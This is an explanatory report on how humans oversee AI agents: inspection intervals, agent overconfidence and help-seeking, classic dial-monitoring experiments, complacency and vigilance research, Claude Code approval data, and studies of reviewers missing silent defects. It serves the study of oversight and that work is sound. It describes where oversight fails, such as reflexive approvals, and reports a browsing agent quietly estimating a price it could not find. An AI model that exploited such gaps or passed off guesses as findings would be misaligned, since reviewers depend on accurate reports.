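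A new model, tool or task is also a reason to reconsider the inspection schedule, even if the agent has made no errors. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that evidence should not justify wider permissions if it has expired or does not apply to the new situation. Good results in a test environment may not carry over to live systems, and skill at analysis is not evidence that an agent can safely act on its conclusions. *Soei* (2026) proposes granting autonomy separately for each class of task and withdrawing it automatically if results get worse, for example after a model upgrade.

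Frequent upgrades limit how much evidence a supervisor can collect about each version of an agent. A company that runs one migration each working day and changes the agent's model every two months gets about 40 runs per version. Even if all 40 are free of errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 7% at 95% confidence. The supervisor can use the old version's record as a starting estimate, but should inspect more closely until the new version has some results of its own. Testing the new version on old tasks can help if those tasks resemble the new work and someone can check the answers.

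A supervisor who relaxes oversight should also keep reading a random sample of the agent's work. A supervisor who stops reading altogether will find no more errors, so the agent's record will look perfect even if it is still making them.

### Letting the agent ask for an inspection

An agent could also stop and call a person when it is unsure. This would be the most efficient trigger if agents could detect when they needed help, since nobody would spend time inspecting sound work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* on 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five missing, ambiguous or contradictory details in its instructions. The agent could ask a simulated human about these details and had to resolve all of them to succeed.

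The table shows how many of the gaps each model resolved by asking, and how many of its questions were relevant.

| Model | Gaps resolved: databases | Relevant questions: databases | Gaps resolved: software | Relevant questions: software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

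With full instructions, the models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for missing information, they solved 5% to 39%. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues found that training a smaller model to ask improved both its questions and its success rate.

Questions asked before the run starts cannot replace questions asked during it, because many gaps become visible only once the work is under way. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 11% of the gaps when it saw only the task description, compared with 61% when it could also explore the database.

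An agent also has to notice when its own work is going wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the chance that a coding agent built on the same model would succeed on each of 100 tasks. The estimates GPT-5.2-Codex made after seeing the finished work averaged 73%, but only 35% of the attempts succeeded. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 77% and 22%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that agents based on GPT-5.1 were overconfident on all five benchmarks it used.

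Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, shows how overconfidence leads to bad decisions. His model concerns a small AI model that can hand over to a stronger one, but the same rule works for a human helper. At the end of a task, the agent should hand over if its chance of being right is below

q − γ/M,

where q is the helper's chance of being right, γ is the cost of asking and M is the loss from a wrong result. Earlier in the task the threshold is higher, because handing over also saves the cost of the remaining work.

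Suppose the helper is right 90% of the time, asking uses 10 minutes of reviewer time, and a wrong result uses 50. The agent should then ask whenever its chance of success is below 70%. An agent with a 35% chance should ask, but it won't if it estimates its chance at 73%. Its expected loss is then 32.5 reviewer-minutes, compared with 15 if it had asked. Shaikh proves that the extra loss from such mistakes depends on how well calibrated the agent's estimates are, meaning how closely they match its actual success rates.

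If an agent is consistently overconfident, a supervisor can correct its estimates using past results. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that a forecast that never changes can be perfectly calibrated and still not help predict which runs will fail. An agent that gave every copy of the example run a 45% chance of success would be right on average, but it would ask for help either every time or never.

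Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chance of success a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through a run. Confidence fell during 71% of the GPT runs and 97% of the Claude Opus 4.5 runs, but it fell by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. When a successful GPT run was compared with a failed one, the successful run had the higher estimate only 51% to 53% of the time, barely better than chance. If falling confidence triggered an inspection, people would interrupt sound runs almost as often as failing ones.

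Telling the model to look for bugs in the finished work helped more. The share of failed attempts that received an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%, although the review cost about twice as much. For GPT, the instruction lowered the estimates by a similar amount for failed and successful attempts. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered them more for failed attempts, though that difference could be due to chance.

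Requests from the agent can still reduce the number of scheduled inspections. Suppose the migration agent immediately notices 36% of its serious errors and stops for help, matching the highest share of gaps resolved in the software tasks. The hazard of unnoticed errors falls from 0.1 to 0.064 per hour, and the best interval between inspections rises from 77 to 97 minutes. At 61%, the highest share in the database tasks, the interval would be about two hours. Noticing a gap in the instructions may be easier than noticing a mistake, so both intervals are probably too long. A supervisor should lengthen the interval only after using inspections to measure what share of the agent's errors it had already reported.

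## How people sample instruments

People without a calculated schedule look when something catches their eye or when they feel they have waited long enough. Most of the direct evidence on this comes from experiments with dials, because a camera can record exactly where and when an observer looks.

### Four dials, then six

John Senders ran his first experiment in 1954 and published it in 1964. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, describe the set-up. Five students watched four dials with randomly moving pointers and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. They did this for an hour a day on 30 days, and Senders analysed three minutes of film of their eyes from each hour. The bandwidths of the four signals ranged from 0.08 to 0.64 cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). The number of glances per second at a dial with bandwidth W was close to

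0.05 + 2.44W,

with a correlation of 0.98 between bandwidth and glance rate. The sampling theorem requires 2W, so the students looked a little more often than they needed to. Their glance rates settled within two or three hours of practice, but they kept getting better at catching the crossings for about 20 hours.

For the 1966 NASA report, Senders and colleagues had five high-school students watch six dials. The dials stood in two rows of three, and neighbouring dials were about 12 degrees apart in the student's field of view. The dials' bandwidths added up to 1.20 Hz, just below the 1.25 Hz that the researchers thought would fully occupy an observer. The students practised for ten hours before the filming. The researchers promised them bonuses for accuracy but paid the bonuses at random.

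The table shows the averages from the main experiment. They come from only three students, because one dial failed for the fourth and the camera ran at the wrong speed for the fifth.

| Bandwidth of the dial (Hz) | Glances per second on film | Corrected rate | Rate predicted by theory (2W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
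| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The students looked more often at faster dials, as the theory predicts, but the differences were much smaller than predicted. Even after the correction, they looked at the slowest dial nearly four times as often as they needed to and at the fastest dial slightly too rarely.

### Glances that a camera cannot count

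The correction accounts for repeat glances. If an observer reads a dial and then decides to read it again, their eyes don't move, so the film shows one long glance instead of two. Senders and colleagues assumed that the probability of looking at a dial next equals its share of the total bandwidth, whatever the observer looked at last. The fastest dial has 0.48 of the 1.20 Hz, or 40%, so the film would miss 40% of the looks at it. Dividing the filmed rate of 0.49 by 0.6 gives a corrected rate of 0.82. The slowest dial has only 2.5% of the bandwidth, so its rate hardly changes. The correction raises the slope of the line relating glance rate to bandwidth from 0.64 to 1.34.

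This correction takes each dial's share of looks from the theory, so it partly assumes what the experiment should test. Only about 24% of the filmed glances went to the fastest dial. Calculating the shares that would have produced the filmed rates instead gives the fastest dial 27% of the looks and a corrected rate of 0.68 per second. The slope is then about 1.0.

Glance lengths also suggest that the original correction is too large. If the film had merged as many repeat looks as the correction assumes, the average recorded glance at the fastest dial should have lasted about 60% longer than one at the slowest. It lasted only 18% longer (0.49 seconds against 0.42).

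The slope of 2.44 from the first experiment is probably a corrected figure too. The line gives 1.61 glances per second at the fastest dial and 1.52 at the other three combined. A camera could hardly record more glances at one dial than at all the others, because a new glance at a dial is counted only after the eyes have been somewhere else. The fairest comparison between the two experiments therefore uses slopes of 2.44 and 1.34, and the second experiment still fits the theory much less well.

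### Why slow dials get too many glances

Senders and colleagues suggested that people look at slow dials earlier than an ideal observer would because they forget the last reading. They become less certain of the pointer's position as their memory fades, as well as because it may have moved. An ideal observer would look at the two slowest dials only every 17 and 10 seconds, which may be long enough for a person to forget. Observers with almost no spare time can make the extra looks only by looking less at the fast dials. Forgetting would also explain why the first experiment fitted the theory better, since its slowest dial needed a look about every six seconds. But neither experiment measured memory directly.

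The speed of the pointers may also have helped. An observer who can see a pointer's speed needs only half as many looks, and speed is easier to see on a fast dial. The slowest pointers may have seemed to stand still in a half-second glance. The researchers also admitted that they had not made the signals' swings exactly equal. If the fast signals had slightly smaller swings, they were less likely to cross the limit, and the students had less reason to check them.

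The researchers also suspected that their signals were too predictable, because they had made them by adding sine waves together and the pointers seemed to swing like pendulums. They repeated the experiment using electronic noise, and the students said the new signals were much harder to monitor. The two students whose films the researchers analysed looked away from the dials only about 0.5% of the time, compared with about 5% in the other experiments.

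The slope before correction was 0.61, almost the same as in the main experiment, but the corrected slope rose to about 1.5. The researchers took this increase as support for the theory, although it came from the correction, which roughly doubled the rate for the fastest dial because that dial now had half of the total bandwidth.

Another possible explanation is that people adopt a simpler routine when they have too much to do. Donk tested this in *The effect of secondary task load on visual sampling behaviour* by having people monitor a fast or a slow instrument while doing a difficult tracking task, an easy one or none. The extra work generally made no difference to how they sampled the instrument, which is evidence against this explanation.

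### The dial that stopped

The fastest dial failed during the main experiment. Its pointer never moved during the recording, and the student watching it did not know why. The other students looked at this dial about 30 times a minute. The rate at which she looked at it fell as follows.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glances | 20 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

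The number of times she looked at the stopped pointer halved roughly every two minutes. The pointer had normally moved so fast that a few looks should have shown that something was wrong, but she looked 59 times before she stopped looking. She may have been checking whether it had started again, though by the end she looked so rarely that she would probably not have noticed if it had.

She used the time she saved to look at the other dials. In total, she gave them 1.14 more glances per second than the theory predicts, divided almost equally among them. An ideal observer would not have needed these extra glances. She is only one person, but her results suggest that someone with time to spare may spend it on whatever is in front of them instead of on the instruments that most need watching.

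A reviewer could treat a stalled agent the same way. If its status page reads "waiting for database access" at six visits in a row, the reviewer has good reason to visit less often. But the agent may get access an hour later and start changing records when nobody is looking. An automatic message when the status changes would avoid this problem without extra visits.

### Status lights and duplicate signals

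Another experiment in the 1966 report resembles a choice that a supervisor has to make about what to display. The researchers replaced the 0.12 Hz dial with an indicator that showed only whether the signal was over the limit, like a red or green status light. On average, students looked at it 0.22 times a second, compared with 0.28 for the ordinary dial. Three of the five looked at it much less often, but one looked 0.41 times a second. A status light doesn't show when a value is getting close to its limit, so some people may check it more often to compensate.

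In the other experiment, two dials showed nearly the same signal, with a correlation of 0.9, so an observer who knew this could have learned most of what one showed by reading the other. Only one of the five students noticed, and as a group they spent just 7% less time on the two dials than the researchers expected for two unrelated ones. Reviewers may likewise waste time reading both an agent's progress messages and its summary if the two repeat the same information. The supervisor would have to tell them about the overlap or remove one of the two.

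### What draws the eye

Senders could not tell what a pointer was doing at the moment someone looked at it, because he filmed people's eyes but not the dials. In a 2018 experiment, Eisma and colleagues recorded both. They showed 86 university students seven 90-second videos of six moving dials, with the same bandwidths as in 1966, and asked them to press the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a line, which was at a different angle on each dial.

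The glance rates closely matched the older results. Without correction for repeat looks, the slope was again about 0.6. But these students had practised for only 20 seconds, on a single dial, so they could not have learned the bandwidths in advance and were instead reacting to what they saw. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the line as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked more at dials whose pointers were moving fast, whether towards the line or away from it. When a slow dial's pointer happened to move quickly, it attracted about as much attention as the fast dials.

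The layout also mattered, because a few centimetres of eye movement changed how often students looked at each dial. When the two fastest dials were in the middle of the panel, students looked at the fastest dial about four times as often as at the slowest. When the slowest dials were in the middle and the fastest in the corners, they looked at the fastest less than twice as often as at the slowest.

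Students caught only about half of the crossings, although they had nothing else to do. They caught at least 47% on each of the faster dials but only 31% on the slowest, where crossings were rare, even though they looked at it more often than the theory requires.

The students must have seen a pointer from the corner of an eye to judge its speed before looking at it. Senders had placed his dials far apart and used thin pointers to prevent this. *Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023) tested whether it happened anyway. In the experiment, 33 students watched one-minute versions of the same videos, once normally and once through a window that followed their gaze and showed only the dial they were looking at.

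| | Full view | Only the current dial visible |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of glance rate against bandwidth | 0.47 | 0.095 |
| Crossings caught | 46.8% | 31.1% |
| False alarms per minute | 7.0 | 3.5 |

According to the fitted lines, students with the full view looked at the fastest dial about 1.8 times as often as the slowest, compared with only about 1.2 times for students with the window. With the window, a pointer's speed no longer affected when students looked at it. They also stayed longer on each dial and pressed the space bar less often, so they had fewer false alarms partly because they were more cautious.

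*On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020), a review of Senders's models, concluded that his findings were clearly replicable. The later experiment also supports the pattern he found, but it casts doubt on his explanation that observers learn how often each dial needs checking. Much of the pattern may come from movement that people notice at the edge of vision.

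People can learn, to some extent, to give faster dials more attention. Even with the window, students attended to these dials more in the last 15 seconds of a video than in the first 15. The dials changed positions between videos, so students had to start again each time. Someone who watched the same panel for weeks might rely much less on peripheral vision.

### Pilots and Wickens's model

Before Senders's experiment, Paul Fitts and colleagues had filmed the eyes of 40 pilots as they landed aircraft by instruments. They concluded that pilots look most often at the most important instruments and longest at those that are hardest to read. Designers later used these results to move the most-viewed instruments to the middle of the panel. But as Eisma and colleagues explain, Fitts did not record what the instruments showed. Moray later suggested that pilots may have looked at some instruments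 often because the pointers moved fast, rather than because the instruments were important.

Senders and colleagues also reanalysed eye movements from studies of pilots to test whether the number of looks at each instrument could alone predict how often pilots' eyes moved between any two. If each look is independent of the last, the share of moves between two instruments, in either direction, is twice the product of their shares of looks. With 30% of looks at one instrument and 20% at another, 12% of moves would be between them. The predictions for landings, turns and level flight were not exact, but the researchers thought a designer would have reached the same practical conclusions from them as from the real data. This supports the assumption behind the correction for repeat glances, but does not explain why pilots looked at some instruments more than others.

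The psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues later combined the competing explanations in one model, called SEEV after its four factors. Salience is how much something stands out. Effort is the work of looking at it, such as moving the eyes or head. Expectancy is how often the person expects something to happen there, which Senders measured as bandwidth. Value is how much it matters if they miss it. Salience, expectancy and value make the person more likely to look, and effort makes them less likely to.

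Wickens and colleagues introduced the model in a 2003 study of pilots using advanced displays, and researchers have since applied it to drivers and to what pilots notice in the cockpit. Eisma and colleagues say that experiments widely support it. Their own results fit three of its factors, but all their dials were equally important, so they could not test the value factor. They also note that the factors overlap, since a high-bandwidth dial moves faster and so stands out more. They did not compare the model's accuracy with that of rival models.

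Expectancy corresponds roughly to the hazard rate in the square-root rule, value to the loss per hour, and effort to the time an inspection takes. Salience has no counterpart in the rule, because a conspicuous event does not necessarily cause a large loss. If an agent prints a bright red warning about a slow network connection but nothing when it misreads a date column, the warning will draw the reviewer's attention away from the error. Wickens and Jason McCarley therefore advise designers to make important events conspicuous and to put the sources that people need to check most often close together. For someone supervising several agents, that could mean keeping the riskiest ones on the same screen and highlighting their irreversible actions.

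### Avoiding long intervals

People in the dial experiments lost almost nothing by looking unnecessarily. *Supervisory sampling and control* (Thomas Sheridan and William Rouse, 1972) describes a prediction task that penalized each reading. Participants tried to keep a control setting close to a randomly varying signal, and their score combined these penalties with the squared difference between the signal and their setting. They still avoided long intervals between readings.

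Sheridan and Rouse also worked out what version of the task would have made each person's behaviour closest to optimal. The same method works for a reviewer. In the example run, the best interval is 77 minutes. A reviewer who inspects every 40 minutes acts as if the hazard rate were 0.37 per hour instead of 0.1, or as if an inspection took 80 seconds instead of five minutes. If the reviewer believes the agent makes that many errors, they can check this against the record of past runs. If not, they are probably underestimating how long their inspections take.

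The mistake does little harm here. Inspecting every 40 minutes raises the total of inspection time and expected loss from 7.7 to 9.5 reviewer-minutes per hour. Reviewers who worry about long gaps will also find some errors sooner. The opposite habit, complacency, means looking too rarely at a machine that usually works.

### From dials to agent logs

An observer can read a dial in about 0.4 seconds, but an inspection in the example run takes about five minutes, or 750 times as long. Taking extra looks did little harm at an instrument panel, but the same habit could use up a large part of a reviewer's working day. The experiment by Sheridan and Rouse is therefore in one way a better guide to reviewing than Senders's experiments, because its participants had to decide whether each reading was worth taking.

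A reviewer also has to read a log to find an error such as a wrong date in line 300, because no movement in their peripheral vision will alert them to it. Someone who opens one agent's log at a time is in much the same position as the students who could see only one dial at a time, and those students hardly adjusted how often they looked at each dial to how fast it moved. A reviewer of several agents may therefore divide their inspections too evenly unless someone has worked out a schedule.

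Suppose a reviewer supervises two agents with the same costs as the example run, but one has a hazard of 0.4 per hour and the other 0.025, a 16-fold difference like that between the fastest and slowest dials. Under the square-root rule, the reviewer should inspect the first agent four times as often as the second, every 39 minutes rather than every 155. Inspections and expected losses then total about 19.4 reviewer-minutes per hour. If the reviewer divides the same number of inspections equally between the agents, the total rises by 18%, to 22.9.

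A dashboard with moving charts would have some of the advantages of the dials, because a reviewer could notice a sudden rise in spending while reading something else. But students looked at fast pointers even when the pointers were moving away from the limit. Similarly, a reviewer watching several logs scroll on one screen may keep looking at the busiest agent, whether or not it is the riskiest. Charts of how far each value is from its limit would probably be more useful than scrolling text, though they would still not reveal the misread dates.

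Forgetting is probably a bigger problem with agents than with dials. If observers lost track of a pointer within 17 seconds, a reviewer who returns after 77 minutes of other work is unlikely to remember which tables the agent had finished or which doubts they had meant to follow up. A short note at the end of each inspection would record both and make the next inspection faster. A reviewer can also look back through the log, so the low share of crossings that students caught can't be used to estimate how many errors a reviewer would find.

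The experiments give little reason to trust a reviewer's sense of when to inspect an agent. Students with no practice did well when movement guided them but badly without it, and a log has no such guidance. A timer set to the calculated interval does not depend on what the reviewer can see or remember, and it works even when the agent has shown no change for hours.

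## People watching reliable machines and AI agents

The students in the dial experiments looked at slow dials more often than they needed to, but supervisors of reliable machines have a reputation for looking too rarely. They can go for hours without seeing a failure, and when they miss one, critics often blame complacency. Whether this criticism is fair depends on how often they should have been looking.

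### What counts as complacency

Suppose the migration agent misreads the date column ten minutes after an inspection, and the reviewer finds the error 67 minutes later, at the next one. The company loses more than an hour of work, but a reviewer on the 77-minute schedule has done nothing wrong. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that even an optimal monitor of an automated machine misses some failures, so a missed failure isn't enough to show that an operator was complacent. An investigator has to show that the operator looked less often than an optimal monitor would have. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about safety investigations, quotes their warning that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

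This test requires someone to work out the optimum. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) did so for a flight simulation in which people handled several tasks and a machine handled one. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents their model, which scores how efficient each way of dividing attention is. When they applied it to data from an earlier experiment, people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it inefficiently, which looked like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency would have made it less efficient, so they may simply have been learning the task.

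In this model, the best sampling strategy doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is. Under the square-root rule, however, the interval between inspections gets longer as the hazard falls. Different assumptions about losses can produce this difference. The square-root rule is based on the assumption that the loss grows for as long as an error goes unnoticed, but some errors do all their damage at a deadline.

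Suppose an error in the example run costs nothing if the reviewer finds it within w hours and L reviewer-minutes otherwise. A reviewer who inspects every T hours, with T longer than w, finds a share w/T of errors in time. The total cost per hour is then

c/T + λL(1 − w/T) = λL + (c − λLw)/T.

If λLw is greater than c, the total falls as T gets shorter, until T reaches w and the reviewer finds every error in time. Inspecting more often only adds to the total. With a deadline (w) of one hour, a loss (L) of 300 reviewer-minutes and five minutes per inspection (c), the reviewer should inspect every hour if the hazard (λ) is above 1/60 per hour, and never if it is below. Agents with hazards of 0.1 and 0.025 per hour should therefore both be inspected hourly, whereas the square-root rule would give intervals of 77 and 155 minutes.

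Likewise, the sampling rate needed to reconstruct a signal depends on how fast the signal varies, not on how often the automation fails. So a reviewer who checks an agent half as often after it becomes four times as reliable may be behaving optimally or complacently, depending on when errors cause damage.

In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored three automated displays that were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. If errors do more harm the longer they last, people should have looked at the least reliable display about 2.4 times as often as the most reliable. Instead, they divided their attention almost equally and detected about the same share of failures on each display. They may have looked too little at all three, but they did not neglect the most reliable display more than the others. The misread date column is a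 failure in which the automation stays silent, and people in the experiment missed failures of that kind about 2.5 times as often as they missed false alarms.

According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. By Moray and Inagaki's test, an experiment can support that conclusion only if the researchers recorded how often people checked the automation and worked out how often they should have.

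### Long watches and rare errors

A person can look often enough and still miss what is in front of them. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth studied this problem because radar operators were missing signals. In his Clock Test, people spent two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps and occasionally took a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour, about 26% in the second, and only slightly more after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. Sharpe and Tyndall report in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that even highly trained lifeguards become worse at detecting drowning within ten minutes.

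Psychologists disagree about why people get worse at monitoring over time. One theory is that attention is a supply that runs down, but people recover after a short break faster than this suggests. Another is that people start responding automatically to a monotonous task, but this does not explain why they also get worse at complex tasks. Other theories are that suppressing distracting thoughts becomes tiring, or that people's minds keep comparing the task with better uses of their time.

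It also matters whether people stop seeing signals or stop reporting them. *Vigilance and Sustained Attention* summarises a 1979 study by Raja Parasuraman, who found that people became worse at detecting signals only when the task made demands on memory and events came quickly. Otherwise, they mostly became less willing to report them.

An inspection in the example run takes five minutes, which is too short for the decline that Mackworth measured to appear. His volunteers' task was more like inspecting twelve agents in turn, which takes up 71% of the day, or answering permission prompts all afternoon. Unlike the volunteers, a tired reviewer can take a break and reread the log.

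People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued that many of these misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing "no", because the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group later found that the effect persisted with more complicated images even when people could make corrections, which suggests that people also come to expect nothing and stop searching sooner.

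Both explanations are a problem for step-by-step approval, because a person can't take back an approval once the agent has acted. In the example run, about one step in 600 goes seriously wrong, so someone who approved every step would be looking for errors even rarer than Wolfe's rarest tools. A reviewer who inspects every 77 minutes judges more work each time, and about one inspection in eight has a new error to find.

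### How people supervise Claude Code

As people gain experience with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, they more often let it run without any approvals but also interrupt it more often, according to Anthropic's February 2026 study. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. New users interrupted in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

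People were mostly supervising short stretches of work, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, so even in January only about one turn in a thousand lasted that long. Other agents also worked in short stretches. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Runs have since become longer, but we can learn little from these figures about how people supervise an agent for eight hours.

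Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Of people's interruptions, 32% were to correct Claude or supply missing technical context, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not have been asking at the right moments.

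The figure of 0.8% of actions appearing irreversible comes from a different data set of about a million tool calls by Anthropic's customers. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. The involvement figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic interprets the Claude Code figures as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. A less favourable reading is that people got tired of the approval prompts and turned them off. The rise in interruptions seems to support Anthropic's reading, but part of it could come simply from turning approvals off, since someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt.

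As users gain experience, they probably change in some way besides using auto-approval more often. A rough calculation can treat the shares of sessions as shares of turns and assume that experience changes only how often people use auto-approval. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% while auto-approval rises from 20% to 40%, people would then have to interrupt 21% of auto-approved turns and only 1% of the others. Such a large difference is possible but unlikely.

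Experienced users may interrupt Claude more often because they have become better at noticing problems, or because they give it harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. If their tasks are harder, they could interrupt more often and still supervise less well. Suppose 10% of new users' turns need an interruption, compared with 30% of experienced users' turns. New users, who interrupt 5% of turns, would then catch at most half of the problems, and experienced users, who interrupt 9%, would catch at most 30%.

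The study doesn't show how often people looked at Claude's work or how often they should have, and Moray and Inagaki's test requires both. A good supervisor may also look less often because the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The study covers one company's models, and Claude Code is mainly for programming, where tests make work easier to check. It also compares users with different amounts of experience, who may have differed in other ways from the start. The default settings required approval for each action, which pushed new users towards approving actions one at a time. The default changed in August, when Anthropic made "auto mode" standard on most individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action and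 blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

### Approving by habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change by reporting that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Anthropic suggests that many people were approving by reflex.

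A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are inattentive. If 3% of requests are bad, a careful user who refuses exactly those will still approve 97%. To measure attention, a researcher has to know which requests were bad. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, so they were willing to refuse when they had something substantial to judge.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

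The testers also had less to lose than most users, because they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Someone about to delete their own company's database may well read more carefully. Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts that people can't keep approving actions safely, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode stops attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

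If the testers' results applied to the example run, they would weaken the case for approvals. Asking before the agent deletes the old database was worth 37.5 reviewer-minutes when the person had a 75% chance of refusing a mistake. At 13.6% it would be worth 6.8 minutes, and at 5% only 2.5, less than the five minutes an interruption takes. A wrong deletion would still cause the same loss, so the checkpoint before the deletion would matter even more.

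Mitchell and colleagues argue in their August 2026 paper that extended use of agents makes people worse at overseeing them. They build on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able they are to take over when it fails. An agent's supervisor gets used to approving, loses touch with the work and gradually loses the skill to judge it. Careless approvals could also reinforce bad behaviour in models, because companies train them on human feedback.

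This position paper draws on other people's studies, many of them about older kinds of automation or writing with chatbots. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about attention within a session. Testing the claim about lost skill would require following the same supervisors for months.

### How often people find errors in agents' work

Permission prompts show one action at a time, but a reviewer usually has to judge finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people use a coding agent to write six short Python functions each. Two functions were correct, two failed a visible check, and two had a silent defect, meaning they passed the checks but broke a requirement. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

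In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the defect. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the required tests, but the defect remained in 43 cases. In 29 of those 43, they had either run only the required tests or made a general check, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In nine others, they had produced evidence of the defect but failed to recognise it or to fix it properly. People rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would not have helped much.

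People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Anyone who found a defect also had to repair it, so this difference doesn't show that looking longer finds more errors.

Programming skill made a clearer difference. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This fits Mitchell and colleagues' concern about losing skill. But people who had used agents more did no better or worse, so there was no sign that using agents had already harmed their skills.

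*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

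In a later experiment, twelve people judged finished answers, half of which were wrong. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with the standard display. The table compares these results with those from the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues described earlier.

| What people checked | How common errors were | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: permission prompts | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
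| Anthropic: after 50 or more earlier prompts | One dangerous command per session | About 5% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues: code, first three tasks | One silent defect in three tasks | 28% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues: code, last three tasks | One silent defect in three tasks | 51% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: finished answers | Half of the answers | 54% |
| Hossain and colleagues: approval requests | Half of the requests | 45% to 76% |

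People caught the smallest share of errors where errors were rarest, as one would expect from Wolfe's experiment, but the tasks also differed in many other ways. None of these experiments compared how often people caught the same error in short and long logs. The closest is Anthropic's comparison by number of earlier prompts, which measures how long the person had been working, not how much they had to read.

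For the example run, a detection probability of 39% shortens the best interval from 77 to 38 minutes and raises the combined burden of inspections and delay from 7.7 to 15.6 reviewer-minutes per hour. These figures are probably optimistic, because repeated inspections may keep missing the same hard errors. The share of people who resolved a silent defect ranged from 8% for one task to 75% for another.

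### Remedies that researchers have tested

Showing people what they had missed may be one of the better remedies. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how their solutions had performed. Participants had resolved 28% of silent defects in those tasks, and they resolved 51% in the next three. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks produced evidence of the defect, and they were better at recognising it. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since there was no comparison group without feedback.

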